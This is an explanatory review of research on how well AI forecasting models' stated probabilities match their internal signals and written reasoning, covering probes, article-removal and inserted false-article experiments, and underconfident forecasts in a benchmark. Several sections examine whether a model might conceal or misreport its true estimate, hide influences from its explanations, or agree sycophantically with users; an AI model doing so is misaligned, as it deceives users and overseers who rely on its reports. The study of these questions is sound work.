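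A model produces a separate set of activations for every token, and a prompt with its reasoning can run to thousands of tokens. The probe has to condense these into one number, and Sarfati and colleagues tried three methods. Mean pooling averages the activations over the text. Attention pooling takes a weighted average and learns how much weight to give each token. Covariance pooling records which features of the activations tend to rise and fall together across the text.

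The researchers trained 756 probes, one for each combination of layer, pooling method and seven stopping points between the start and the end of the reasoning. Right and wrong answers were easiest to tell apart in layers 19 to 24. Attention probes ranked answers well but were overconfident, while covariance probes ranked them about as well and were much better calibrated. The researchers chose a covariance probe that used layer 21 and stopped at the end of the reasoning.

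In the appendix, the researchers seem to justify this choice by the probes' results on the test questions. If so, the published figures for this probe are probably a little too favourable, because the best of 756 results is partly due to luck. The bias is unlikely to be large, since neighbouring layers gave similar results. For the two other forecasting models in the study, the researchers chose the probe using separate validation questions.

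### The probe was better calibrated

The researchers ran Eternis-Forecaster 8B ten times on each of the 302 test questions. The probe had an expected calibration error of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the model's stated confidence. Stated confidence was close to the observed frequencies below 50% but too high above that. When the model stated about 93% confidence, it was right 70% of the time, and at about 75% it was right 44% of the time.

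All ten runs of a question share one outcome, so the test has far fewer independent outcomes than its 3,020 answers. The overconfidence is still too large to be due to chance. In a related test, about 22% of runs stated more than 0.9, which would correspond to roughly 66 questions here. With that many questions, the sampling error in the share of right answers is around 6 percentage points, while the gap between 93% and 70% is 23 points. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would show an error of a few hundredths on so few questions, so the probe's error of 0.044 is about as low as this test could measure.

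Stated confidence was also stable across most of the temperatures Sarfati and colleagues tested, which ranged from 0.2 to 2.0. Average stated confidence stayed near 50% and accuracy near 37% up to a temperature of about 1.6. Agreement between runs, the other common stand-in for an internal estimate, fell steadily as the temperature rose. The share of a question's runs that gave its most common answer dropped from 66% at the lowest temperature to 30% at the highest.

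The probe kept its advantage on questions from other news sources, but it became less accurate. On Sky Sports questions, its calibration error was 0.064, against 0.089 for stated confidence. On Al Jazeera questions, the error was 0.140 for the probe and 0.178 for stated confidence. The probe was worse calibrated there than stated confidence had been on the original test. Stated confidence also nearly stopped distinguishing right answers from wrong ones on Al Jazeera questions, with an AUROC of 0.587.

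### A gap of scale or a gap of information

Sarfati and colleagues conclude that the model's internal activations contain more information than its written output. They describe its overconfidence as "less a failure of self-knowledge than of self-report".

The discrimination figures make this doubtful for Eternis-Forecaster 8B. The probe had an AUROC of 0.756 and stated confidence had one of 0.758, so the stated numbers were just as good for picking out the answers most likely to be wrong.

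A stated probability can be worse than an internal signal in two ways. The first is a gap of scale, where the stated numbers rank the answers well but are too high or too low. A developer can correct this without access to the activations by fitting a curve to past forecasts and outcomes. For this model, the curve would turn 0.93 into 0.70 and 0.75 into 0.44, lowering the average squared error by 0.23², or about 0.05, in the first group of forecasts and by 0.31², or about 0.10, in the second.

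An information gap exists when a model's internal signal separates right answers from wrong ones better than its stated confidence does. Adjusting the stated numbers with a curve that always rises cannot close this gap, because it keeps the answers in the same order and so doesn't change the AUROC. If the model states 0.80 for two answers and a probe gives one 0.90 and the other 0.50, any correction based only on the stated number will treat the two answers alike.

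The comparison of calibration errors also favored the probe. Training fitted the probe's output to thousands of known outcomes, which taught it how high its probabilities should be overall as well as which events were more likely, while stated confidence received no such correction. A fairer test would fit a curve to stated confidence using the same outcomes before comparing the two. For the forecasting questions, Sarfati and colleagues used only raw probabilities and report no such baseline in the main text or appendices.

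An equal AUROC doesn't prove that the probe and the stated number contain the same information. Two scores can rank answers equally well but make their mistakes on different questions, so that combining them would work better than using either alone. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) gives an example from a related problem, where stated confidence helped predict whether a model would decline to answer a question even after the researchers had recalibrated it and accounted for token probabilities. For Eternis-Forecaster 8B, one could test whether the probe improves predictions of the outcome once the corrected stated confidence is known. Until someone does, the simpler explanation of the published results is that the two differ only in scale.

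### Two general-purpose models

The researchers repeated the comparison on GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air, two models from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. They trained probes on about 12,000 answers to OpenForesight questions with more relevant news passages, but did not train the models further.

| Model | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, probe | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
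| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.758 | 0.756 | 0.093 | 0.044 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.669 | 0.768 | 0.287 | 0.054 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.691 | 0.783 | 0.255 | 0.102 |

Here the probes were better at both calibration and ranking. But the models often drafted an answer or a probability while reasoning, which the probe could pick up from the text. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison without the runs where this happened. For GLM-4.7-Flash, only 423 of 2,960 runs remained. The probe's AUROC was 0.055 higher (95% interval −0.006 to 0.111), so it may have had no advantage. For GLM-4.5-Air, 1,747 runs remained, and the probe's AUROC was 0.110 higher (95% interval 0.069 to 0.149).

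GLM-4.5-Air is thus the study's best example of a gap of information in forecasting. Probes trained on randomly shuffled labels performed near chance, as expected, and the length of the reasoning did not explain the result. As with any probe, this does not show that the model uses the information.

The three probes ranked answers about equally well, with AUROCs between 0.756 and 0.783. The models' stated confidence varied much more on this measure. This may be because training on forecasting had already taught Eternis-Forecaster to put most of the available information into its stated number, leaving mainly an error of scale. But the models also differ in size and origin, and they answered questions with different news passages, so the table isn't enough to confirm this explanation.

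### Mathematics, logic and factual questions

The study includes the missing baseline for mathematics. It tested two versions of Qwen3-8B on competition problems different from those used to fit the probes and the corrections. The corrections came from isotonic regression, which fits the rising curve that best matches past outcomes.

One version had been trained to improve its stated confidence. After correction, its stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.125, lower than the probe's 0.143, but the probe ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.929 against 0.865 for the best alternative. For the other version, which had no such training, the researchers compared the probe with the model's token probabilities. The probe did much better on both measures, with a calibration error of 0.083 against 0.270 for the corrected token probabilities, and an AUROC of 0.894 against 0.752. A simple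 correction can therefore give better calibration than a probe when a model's stated confidence is already informative, as it also is in Eternis-Forecaster 8B.

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, found that much apparently hidden knowledge is a matter of scale. They asked Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, whether each of 1,200 conclusions, half of them valid, followed from a set of premises. The model answered "yes" every time, so it was right half the time, yet a probe on its activations separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964.

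The probe added little to what the model's output scores already showed. A model scores each possible next token before converting the scores into probabilities. The difference between the scores for "yes" and "no" separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.887. The difference was larger for valid conclusions, but "yes" also scored higher than "no" for invalid ones. When Villuri and colleagues moved the cut-off between "yes" and "no" to a value they had fitted on other logical structures, the model's accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. The probe's AUROC was 0.076 higher than that of the score difference for this model, and only 0.008 higher for one with 8 billion parameters.

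Villuri and colleagues distinguish three situations. A verdict may be present in the output scores but on the wrong scale, present in the activations but missing from the output scores, or absent from both. They found an example of the third in a task where the model had to track an ant's position on a grid. On long paths, the output scores and the probe both performed close to chance (0.54 and 0.58). On short paths, the probe did better than the output scores (0.70 against 0.59), so scale did not explain every gap in this task.

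Results on factual questions favour probes more clearly. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested two reasoning models on four sets of trivia and other factual questions. A probe using the activations just before the answer did better than stated confidence in all 24 comparisons of calibration error, AUROC and Brier score. Because AUROC measures how well confidence ranks correct answers above incorrect ones, the probe's advantage came at least partly from information that stated confidence lacked.

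Xi and colleagues also argue that corrections fitted to one set of questions fail on another. Qwen3-14B's stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.178 on the trivia set that supplied the probe's training data, and 0.529 on questions about less familiar entities. A correction just large enough to remove the first error would remove only about a third of the second. The probe's calibration errors on the two sets were 0.015 and 0.014.

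This is a serious objection to relying on corrections in forecasting, where next year's questions always differ from last year's. But the problem was milder for Eternis-Forecaster 8B. Its stated confidence had errors of 0.093, 0.089 and 0.178 on the three sources, and the probe's calibration also worsened on the last one. Like a correction, a probe is fitted to past outcomes and can fail on new questions.

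Even corrected confidence may be of little use for finding mistakes. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) used confidence scores to choose between a model's answer and a human answer on tasks that involve checking facts, reasoning and the behaviour of AI systems. They tested both raw scores and scores corrected by fitting to past outcomes. Across 260 combinations of dataset, score, correction and human-model pairing, even the best rule for choosing was on average 0.3 percentage points less accurate than the better of the two sources alone. They note that better calibration does not necessarily identify more errors. Developers may not need a probe if they only want calibrated numbers, but one may help them tell which answers to distrust.

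### What the probe appears to detect

A probe of a forecasting model might detect that a particular answer is doubtful, or only that the question is hard. The results on Eternis-Forecaster 8B mostly fit the second possibility. A probe that read the model's internal state before reasoning began had an AUROC of about 0.76, practically the same as that of the probe the researchers finally chose. All ten runs of a question have the same text up to that point, so the early probe gives every answer to the question the same score, even when some runs name the right person and others don't.

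When Xi and colleagues compared only answers to the same question, the AUROC of their probe fell to 0.650 for one model and 0.637 for the other. Picking the answer with the highest probe score was about as accurate as picking the most common answer. They concluded that the probe mainly indicates which questions a model can answer.

In forecasting, the news passages are an obvious source of such differences. Eternis-Forecaster 8B was right 86% to 94% of the time when the passages in the prompt mentioned the right answer, and 26% to 33% of the time when they did not. A probe cannot detect which name will prove correct, but the activations could reflect whether the passages offer a plausible candidate or barely address the question. That signal would be useful for calibration, because forecasts on poorly documented questions should be less confident, but it would be weaker evidence that the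 model's internal confidence in its answer is lower than the confidence it reports.

It is unclear how much the model's reasoning adds to the signal. According to the forecasting study's appendix, the probes ranked answers better as the reasoning progressed, but the main text gives nearly the same AUROC before and after reasoning. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), which covers three other domains, probes were better calibrated after the model had produced its solution than before.

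### Removing one article

Sarfati and colleagues tested whether the model's written reasoning accounts for its forecast. They took 354 questions that came with news articles and removed one article at a time, which gave 1,303 comparisons. They ran the model three times on each version of a prompt and averaged the stated probabilities. They then measured how much the wording of the reasoning had changed, using overlap in words and character sequences, and subtracted the change expected between reruns of the same prompt.

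Changes in the stated probability were only weakly related to changes in the reasoning, with a rank correlation of 0.215. In 460 comparisons, removing the article moved the stated probability by more than 0.05. In 107 of those, or 23%, the reasoning changed no more than it did between ordinary reruns. Sarfati and colleagues call this stealth influence, because the article seems to have affected the forecast without detectably changing the explanation.

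Random variation could account for many of these cases, and where the forecast moved by chance, the article had no influence for the reasoning to disclose. If the stated probability varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.066 and removing an article has no effect, the difference between two averages of three runs has a standard deviation of 0.066 × √(2/3), or about 0.054. If these differences follow a normal distribution, 35% of them will exceed 0.05 by chance, the same share as in the experiment (460 of 1,303). The real variation between runs may be smaller, but 0.066 isn't unusual. In *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026), two identical runs of a different small forecaster gave probabilities that differed by 0.06 on average, even though each was the median of five samples.

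Stated probabilities are also hard to compare between runs when answers are free-form, because each refers to whatever answer the model gave in that run. If the model names one candidate at 50% before the removal and another at 50% afterwards, the stated probability is the same although the forecast has changed. If it names the second candidate at 40% instead, the change of 0.10 doesn't show how far its estimate for the first candidate moved.

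The probe's output followed the stated probability much more closely than the reasoning text did. Across the comparisons in this experiment and the next, the sizes of the changes in the probe's output and the stated probability had a rank correlation of 0.565, and the two moved in the same direction in 84% of cases. In the 107 cases where the reasoning did not change, the directions agreed 78.5% of the time, and the probe's output moved by 0.065 on average, compared with 0.088 in other cases where the stated probability changed by about the same amount.

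Sarfati and colleagues call the probe a lie detector for this reason, but the name is misleading. In these cases the stated probability and the internal signal agreed, and the explanation did not match them. If anything, the result supports the view that changes in the stated number reflect changes inside the network. It does not rule out random variation, because the probe's output came from the same runs as the stated probabilities, and a chance difference in how a run developed could have moved both.

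### Inserting a false article

The model's reasoning disclosed its sources much more often when the researchers added a misleading article to the prompt. Another model, Claude Sonnet, wrote one such article for each of 489 questions. It also judged whether the forecaster's reasoning cited the article and whether the reasoning accepted the article's claims.

The forecaster adopted the article's false evidence and mentioned it on 81.2% of the questions. On another 14.7%, it mentioned the article but resisted the evidence. It adopted the evidence without mentioning it on 12 questions, or 2.5%. These percentages overstate the model's transparency in single runs, because a question counted as "mentioned" if any of three runs cited the article. Among single runs that adopted the evidence, 3.8% did not mention it.

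The figure is not comparable to the much higher 23% from the first experiment. That 23% is a share of the comparisons in which the forecast moved noticeably, and it depends on small changes in wording. The lower figure depends on a judge who looks for one conspicuous article. An invented article that contradicts the others is also harder to leave out of an explanation than one of several that agree.

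The more worrying result for users, as Sarfati and colleagues observe, is that the forecaster treated any plausible article as strong evidence, whatever its quality. An attentive reader could notice the false source from the forecaster's explanation, but not from the stated probability alone. Part of the effect may come from adding any new article, so *The Corroboration Illusion* also adds neutral articles and subtracts their effect.

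### Forecasts without reasoning

The last group of experiments used the larger Eternis-Forecaster 32B. The researchers supplied an empty reasoning section so that the model went straight to its answer, a method they call forced answering. They ran the model on each question ten times this way and ten times with its usual reasoning.

On 67% of the test questions, the forced answer matched the answer the model most often gave after reasoning. On two sets of later Al Jazeera questions, it matched on 64% and 56%. The average confidence for each question was almost the same with or without reasoning. The rank correlation was 0.90 on the test questions, and there was no general shift up or down. Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points on the test questions, and by less on the later ones.

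Most of the time, the model finished its written reasoning with an answer and a confidence that it could have given at once. Sarfati and colleagues take this to mean that the forecast is largely fixed before the reasoning begins. That is plausible for the confidence, but less so for the answers, a third of which changed. Since average confidence still barely moved, the stated confidence probably depends more on the question and its news passages than on the particular answer. Alternatively, reasoning may often replace one uncertain guess with another that is about as likely to be right.

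The forced run also shows how the model's token probabilities are spread across possible answers before it reasons. Sarfati and colleagues took the eight most likely answers, rescaled their probabilities to add up to 1, and computed the entropy, −Σ p ln p. Entropy is 0 when one answer has all the probability, about 0.69 when two answers share it equally, and about 2.08 when all eight do. They then split the questions into three equal groups by entropy. After reasoning, the model was right on about 56% of questions in the lowest-entropy group, 39% in the middle group and 13% in the highest.

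For about two-thirds of questions, reasoning concentrated more probability on the leading answer. But when the forced answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it only 4% of the time and settled on the same wrong answer 72% of the time. The right answer was usually missing from the forced run's list of candidates, so choosing more carefully among them would usually not have helped. The model needed better evidence, which is why the researchers suggest another news search for questions with high entropy, though they did not test this.

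The researchers also tested whether the forced run could save work. A simple classifier used the spread of candidate answers to decide whether the model should answer immediately or reason first. This cut the generated text by 30% to 47% and kept accuracy within about one percentage point of full reasoning. Using the model's stated confidence to decide worked less well. Stated confidence reflects how hard a question is, and on many hard questions reasoning changes nothing because the evidence is missing.

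## Why does a forecaster state a number that its own written analysis does not support?

A forecaster's written analysis can point towards one probability while the forecaster states a quite different one. The forecasting company FutureSearch found examples in Bench to the Future 2 (BTF-2), its benchmark of 1,417 yes/no questions about events between October and December 2025. In *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026), agents researched the questions in a frozen collection of about 15 million web documents, so they could not look up the outcomes. The most accurate agent built on a single model used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a short prompt that gave no advice on how to forecast.

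Expert human forecasters then examined 130 of that agent's worst forecasts. They still judged most of them high quality, but found significant reasoning errors in 24. In one type of error, the agent produced a great forecast and then gave a more conservative one instead.

### The New York turnout forecast

*Some rare examples of AIs being underconfident* (Schwarz, 2026) describes an agent forecasting whether New York City's November 2025 mayoral election would draw 1.3 million ballots. The agent multiplied the primary's 1.1 million ballots by 1.22, the historical ratio of general to primary turnout, and got 1.34 million. But it called the ratio "unstable across cycles" and gave a 25% chance. Turnout passed 2 million. Schwarz thinks the agent "chickened out" of a conclusion it had correctly worked out.

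Taken alone, the calculation supports a probability slightly above one half. The estimate is only 3% above the threshold, so a small error in the ratio could put turnout on either side. If the error is normally distributed, the chance of passing 1.3 million is 62% with a standard deviation of 10%, and 56% with a standard deviation of 20%. The agent was right to distrust the ratio, which turned out to be above 1.8. But that distrust is a reason to move the probability towards 50%, and it can't justify lowering it to 25%.

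The agent had other evidence for a low number. According to FutureSearch's *History doesn't repeat itself as often as LLMs think*, no mayoral election had reached 1.3 million ballots since 2001, and the agent anchored on that record. Suppose that the record alone justified a probability of 5%, or odds of 1 to 19, and that the high primary turnout was six times as likely in a year that would reach 1.3 million ballots as in one that would not. Bayes' rule then gives odds of 6 to 19, or 24%. These inputs are invented, but they show that an agent could write down the turnout calculation, estimate about 25%, and report that estimate accurately. The estimate would still be bad, because the old record came from uncompetitive races and was a poor guide to 2025.

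Two of Schwarz's other examples contain no calculation. The agent gave an 8% chance that the UN Security Council would adopt a Gaza ceasefire resolution by the end of the year without a US veto. Its analysis had described what later happened, the adoption of a US-sponsored resolution endorsing the US peace plan, and had noted a precedent and Russia's public support for the plan. The agent also gave a 10% chance that the US or Venezuela would confirm direct contact between their governments, although it wrote that escalation "itself creates pressure for diplomatic engagement". President Trump called President Maduro on 21 November. Both numbers look low given the analyses, but a description of how an event could happen doesn't imply a particular probability, and it is more convincing to a reader who knows that the event happened.

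### What the audit can show

The experts looked only at bad forecasts. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives each of a hundred events a 10% chance, about ten will happen, and for many of those ten, its written analysis will mention the way the event came about. An auditor who sees only those ten could conclude that the forecaster ignored its own reasoning.

Liptay and colleagues ran the agent twice and kept only the errors that occurred in both runs, which makes random variation an unlikely cause. They also chose about half of the 130 questions by comparing the agent with a more accurate forecasting system that FutureSearch had built, to show that a better forecast was possible at the time. The comparison reduces hindsight bias but doesn't remove it, because a question counted as a failure only if the better system's forecast was closer to the actual outcome.

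The 24 errors are 1.7% of all the questions, though the experts did not check 1,287 of them. The paper doesn't break the 24 down by type, but it describes the dominant failures as misjudging leaders' incentives, their follow-through on stated plans, and how institutions work. Schwarz calls his examples rare, and FutureSearch describes the pattern as "rarer" than the other failures it found. FutureSearch sells access to the more accurate system, so it benefits from showing weaknesses in a general-purpose model, although the paper declares no competing interests.

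Even with better sampling, a written analysis may leave out things that affected the number, as the experiments that removed news articles suggested. Another FutureSearch comparison, *Measuring one way AIs lack self-awareness* (Schwarz, 2026), gives a reason to expect such omissions. A model ranked ten features of good forecasting by how prominent they were in each analysis. Reasons why the forecast might be wrong were among the top three in 9.5% of the Opus agent's analyses, compared with 37.8% for the better system. The better system wrote under set headings for and against, which probably explains part of the difference. Still, if an agent rarely writes down its doubts, a number that reflects them will look lower than the text supports.

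### Errors in the other direction

The same agent also made forecasts that were much too high and some low forecasts that matched their analyses well. FutureSearch's *Agents sometimes catastrophize* describes cases in which the agent judged only the most extreme version of an event. The table gives examples from the paper and FutureSearch's posts, all for the last months of 2025.

| Event | Forecast | Happened? | What the analysis emphasised |
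|---|---|---|---|
| The EU amends its Iran nuclear sanctions again | 95% | No | Amendments every two or three months that year |
| The Argentine peso loses at least 8% | 85% | No | A 6.5% fall in five days |
| Nigerian university staff declare a new strike of at least a week | 72% | No | The union's threats to escalate |
| The US carries out an air or drone strike in Venezuela | 15% | Yes | Obstacles to a large attack |
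| Inspectors visit an Iranian nuclear site other than Bushehr | 7% | Yes | Iran's break with the inspection agency |

In all five cases the number broadly fits the analysis, and the analysis was wrong or incomplete. The peso forecast was too high, so it doesn't belong among Schwarz's examples of underconfidence. The forecast matched its written analysis, which had seven sourced paragraphs on depreciation and one bullet point on the election that reversed it.

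The full record of the Nigerian case shows that an agent's final analysis can omit evidence it had read. The agent had paraphrased a statement that the union would meet again before deciding on further action. Its final analysis left out this condition but kept the union president's warning that there would be "no going back".

Across all the questions, the Opus agent's forecasts show little sign of being generally too low. The calibration part of its Brier score was 0.005, which corresponds to a typical gap of about 7 percentage points between its forecasts and how often events happened. Liptay and colleagues describe the leading agents' calibration curves as sagging, which normally means events happened less often than the forecasts implied.

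### No calculation between the text and the number

Forecasting agents usually give a probability alongside a written analysis, and a mismatch could arise just because nothing forces the number to follow from the text. If that is the cause, we would expect errors in any direction.

*From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* tests AuditForecast, a system that shows how it derives each probability. The agent computes a starting probability from a quantitative model, assigns a multiplier to each further factor, and applies the multipliers to the odds. With GPT-5.4 on questions about stock prices, 73% of the multipliers pointed in the right direction and 66% were about the right size. The agent overstated factors much more often than it understated them. It also left out some evidence it had found. News of an Iran ceasefire drove the market on 22 April 2026, and the search summaries often mentioned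 it, but only about half of the forecasts for that day included it as a factor. Another language model made these judgments after the outcomes were known, so hindsight may have influenced them.

Replacing the multiplication with a prose judgment raised the Brier score from 0.0764 to 0.0815. The test covered only 37 events, and Murphy's explicit derivation had made forecasts less accurate, so it is unclear how much accuracy agents lose by skipping the arithmetic.

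Agents differ in how well their numbers fit their reasoning. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), a language model rated this fit on a scale with a maximum of 4, and the scores of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash differed by 0.30. Human ratings differed from the language model's by less than 0.5 on average. That limit is larger than the 0.30 gap, so the agreement doesn't confirm that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash really differ.

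### Training on human ratings

Schwarz suggests that training against overconfidence may have made the model too cautious. Developers further train models partly on people's ratings of their answers. If raters penalise confident mistakes, a model could learn to give guarded numbers, either near 50% or near whatever outcome seems safest. It could instead learn to give numbers that are too extreme if raters prefer answers that sound assured.

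The best evidence on the direction comes from Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, who gave 16 models short scenarios, such as a person taking an exam. They asked separately for the probability of the good outcome, s⁺, and of the bad outcome, s⁻, in percent. The two should add up to 100. They then computed

skew = s⁺ − (100 − s⁻)

and called a positive result optimism and a negative one pessimism. Fourteen models had a positive skew. The exceptions were Claude Opus 4.6, at −5.1, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, at −7.7.

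The formula doesn't support those labels because it simplifies to s⁺ + s⁻ − 100, which stays the same if the good and bad outcomes swap places. Cho and Koshiyama's opening example, a startup with a 70% chance of success and a 15% chance of failure, scores −15, which would make it pessimistic. Skew measures whether a model's probabilities for two opposite outcomes add up to too much or too little. GPT-5.4's totalled about 110 and Opus 4.6's about 95.

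Read this way, the result is more relevant to BTF-2, because it suggests that Opus 4.6 slightly underestimates the probability of whatever event a question names. But the shortfall averages only about 2.5 points per question, far too small to explain a drop from 55% to 25%.

Cho and Koshiyama also compared 11 open models before and after the further training. Skew fell by 5.6 to 16.2 points in all five Qwen models and rose by 15.2 to 40.9 points in all four Llama models. Further training can change stated probabilities substantially, and the direction depends on the developer. The comparison did not separate the effect of human ratings from the effects of the rest of that training, and it included no Claude models.

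Newer models show a similar split between developers. In *rTaste* (2026), agents designed early-stage research experiments and forecast their results. GPT-6 Astra, two other OpenAI models and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 stated probabilities higher than the events' actual frequency, while Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 stated probabilities lower than it. This fits the idea that Anthropic's training produces lower numbers, but doesn't show which part of the training is responsible.

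A prompt can also encourage caution. The prompt in *AlphaBet* (2026) warns the model that "a confident error is the costliest mistake" under the scoring rule. The Opus agent in BTF-2 had no such instruction, so any caution in its forecasts must have had another cause.

### Rewards for right answers

Developers also train models on questions with known answers, and often reward only whether the answer is right. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, an answer with probability c of being right has an expected reward of c, whatever confidence the model states. The model therefore gains nothing by stating its confidence accurately. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* points out that such rewards treat a confident error like a cautious guess, so calibration can get worse while accuracy improves.

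The argument explains why stated confidence might be wrong, but not whether it would be too high or too low. Training on the outcomes of events can also distort stated confidence. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that long training of this kind can push forecasts towards 0% or 100%, and the work it cites used the Brier score as the reward. One possible reason is that the model has started to memorise the training outcomes, and extreme forecasts score best on outcomes it has memorised. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* notes the opposite risk, that rewards based only on outcomes may in some setups teach a model to state the base rate.

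In BTF-2, 27.3% of the events happened, so a model that had learned only the base rate would forecast about 27% every time. The agent built on xAI's Grok 4.20 came closest to this pattern. It was the best calibrated of the four leading agents but the least accurate. Liptay and colleagues compare it to a meteorologist who always forecasts London's average chance of rain, but they don't show that training caused the pattern.

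In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026), every model trained with a reward that included calibration had a lower Brier score and calibration error on 965 new questions than the original model. But right-or-wrong rewards are a poor explanation for the New York forecast. They don't constrain a model's stated confidence, but they also don't encourage it to state a lower number than its own calculation supports.

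### Expecting things to stay the same

Most events in forecasting questions don't happen, so a forecaster that habitually predicts no change is often right. The habit causes errors when the situation has changed and the forecaster doesn't adjust enough. Yuan and colleagues found that models under-reacted in this way when given a relevant news item.

The habit would produce low probabilities for events that break a pattern and high probabilities for events that continue one. This fits the BTF-2 cases better than caution does. The agent gave a 25% chance to a turnout not seen since 2001, and a 95% chance to another EU amendment after a year of regular amendments. In the EU case, it noted that a large package in September might reduce the need for further action, but dismissed a pause as contrary to "established patterns". FutureSearch reports seeing this error more often than its reverse, though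 it bases this on a collection of cases rather than a count.

Models may also lean towards the word "no" itself. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, gave five models questions about legal texts, first as a choice between two labels and then as yes/no questions. In English, the yes/no form raised the number of answers on the "no" side by 31% to 203%. When Braun asked whether the model disagreed with a label, so that "no" meant accepting it, four of the five models still chose the "no" side more often than before. However, the study used older models, such as GPT-4o, and found no clear pattern in German or Polish. Giving a one-word answer about a legal text is also very different from researching a question and estimating a probability.

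Reversing the New York question, to ask whether turnout will be below 1.3 million, would help to separate these explanations. An agent that bases its forecast on the historical pattern should answer 75%. An agent that leans towards "no", or towards low probabilities for whatever event the question names, should answer less than 75%, and its two forecasts would add up to less than 100%.

### Agreement with the user

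Raters may also prefer answers that agree with them, which could teach a model to move its forecasts towards what the user seems to expect. Forecasts would then be too high for a hopeful user and too low for a sceptical one. A neutral question would not cause this error, because it gives no sign of what the user expects.

Studies of forecasting offer little evidence that sycophancy explains the mismatch. When Cho and Koshiyama changed the person in their scenarios from a stranger to the user or the user's friend, skew changed by less than 2 points in the two models they tested. They conclude that sycophancy does not explain the bias. The test is fairly weak, because it changed whom the scenario concerned but not what the user said they expected. Braun's results also count against a general tendency to agree, since in English the models accepted a label less often when asked whether they agreed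 with it.

The BTF-2 prompt contained a request for the most accurate forecast possible and no opinion about the outcome, so the Opus agent's errors are unlikely to come from agreeing with the user.

### Error and misreporting

A wrong number is evidence of concealment only if two conditions hold. The model must have had a different estimate when it wrote the number, and the expected effects of the report, such as a reward or a user's reaction, must have shaped what it wrote. The New York forecast could have arisen in several ways that don't meet both:

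- The model had no settled estimate, and 25% was simply a plausible number to write after a mixed discussion.
- Its estimate was 25% because it gave the historical record too much weight.
- Its estimate was about 55%, but a habit from training lowered the stated number regardless of the consequences.

Only the last case involves a gap between the model's estimate and its report, and even that gap would not be concealment in the sense above. The model would be concealing its estimate if it estimated 55% but stated 25% because it expected a higher number to be penalised. The published analysis looks the same in all four cases.

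Inconsistent forecasts don't show concealment either. A system may give a candidate a higher chance of winning by at least 5% of the vote than by at least 1%, even though every win by at least 5% is also a win by at least 1%. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) treats such contradictions as errors that arise because systems usually answer each question separately, and it uses the written reasoning to reconcile the forecasts.

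To misreport its own estimate, a model also needs some access to it. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, tested whether models could use knowledge of their internal states to make strategic choices, without asking them to describe those states. Leading models released since early 2024 showed increasingly strong evidence of certain metacognitive abilities. These abilities make misreporting possible in principle, but the results don't show that it happens in forecasts.

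*rTaste* offers weak evidence against forecasting agents having much unreported knowledge. The agents that designed the experiments had read and searched more than their written plans contained, yet their forecasts were not measurably better than those of a model that saw only the source paper and the plans. The agents' Brier score was better by 0.006, with a 95% interval that included zero. Because the experiment scored only stated forecasts, it can't show whether the agents knew no more than that model or knew more and left it out of their forecasts.

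The second condition is difficult to apply to habits learned in training. If developers rewarded cautious numbers, the consequences of past reports shaped the habit, even if the model no longer responds to consequences when it forecasts. Researchers can test whether it still responds by keeping the evidence fixed and changing the consequences the model expects its number to have, as experiments on stakes do. They would also need to measure the model's estimate separately, since changing the consequences might change the estimate itself. Outside researchers cannot do this by training a probe on Claude Opus 4.6, because Anthropic has not released the model's weights.

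## How does raising a warning differ from giving a probability?

An AI forecaster needs only evidence about a river to estimate a 12% chance that it will flood a warehouse tonight. A warning is a message meant to make someone act on a possible event, such as a call that wakes the warehouse manager. To decide whether to call, the system also needs to know how disruptive an unnecessary call would be and how much damage a flood would do if nobody moved the stock. The system might also escalate, which means handing a decision to a person instead of acting on its own answer. Whether it should escalate depends on how valuable that person's time is and how much harm the system's mistakes would do.

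A system's not raising a warning is weak evidence about its probability estimate, because the decision to warn also depends on how bad a false alarm or a missed event would be. Two forecasters can both estimate a 12% chance of a flood and report it accurately, yet only one calls the manager because they assume different consequences.

### The warning threshold

Let p be the probability of the event, c_FA the cost of a false alarm and c_miss the cost of a missed event. Count a correct warning and a correct silence as costing nothing. A warning is a mistake only if the event doesn't happen, so its expected cost is (1 − p)c_FA. Silence is a mistake only if the event does happen, so its expected cost is p × c_miss. Warning is at least as good as silence when

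(1 − p)c_FA ≤ p × c_miss, or p ≥ c_FA / (c_FA + c_miss).

*Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula to check whether language models act on their own probabilities. Only the ratio of the costs matters, so costs of 1 and 10 give the same threshold as costs of 100 and 1,000.

| False alarm | Missed event | Threshold | Forecast | Expected cost of warning | Expected cost of silence | Better choice |
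|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.091 | 12% | 0.88 | 1.20 | Warn |
| 1 | 1 | 0.500 | 40% | 0.60 | 0.40 | Stay silent |
| 10 | 1 | 0.909 | 80% | 2.00 | 0.80 | Stay silent |

In the first row, the forecaster should warn about an event that it expects not to happen. If it is perfectly calibrated, 88 of every 100 such warnings will be false alarms. A high share of false alarms therefore does not prove that the forecasting is bad, although an institution may still penalise a forecaster for them. In the last row, the event is likely but the forecaster should stay silent. This might be the case if the event were a brief power cut and the only available precaution were to close a factory.

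### The cost-loss model in weather forecasting

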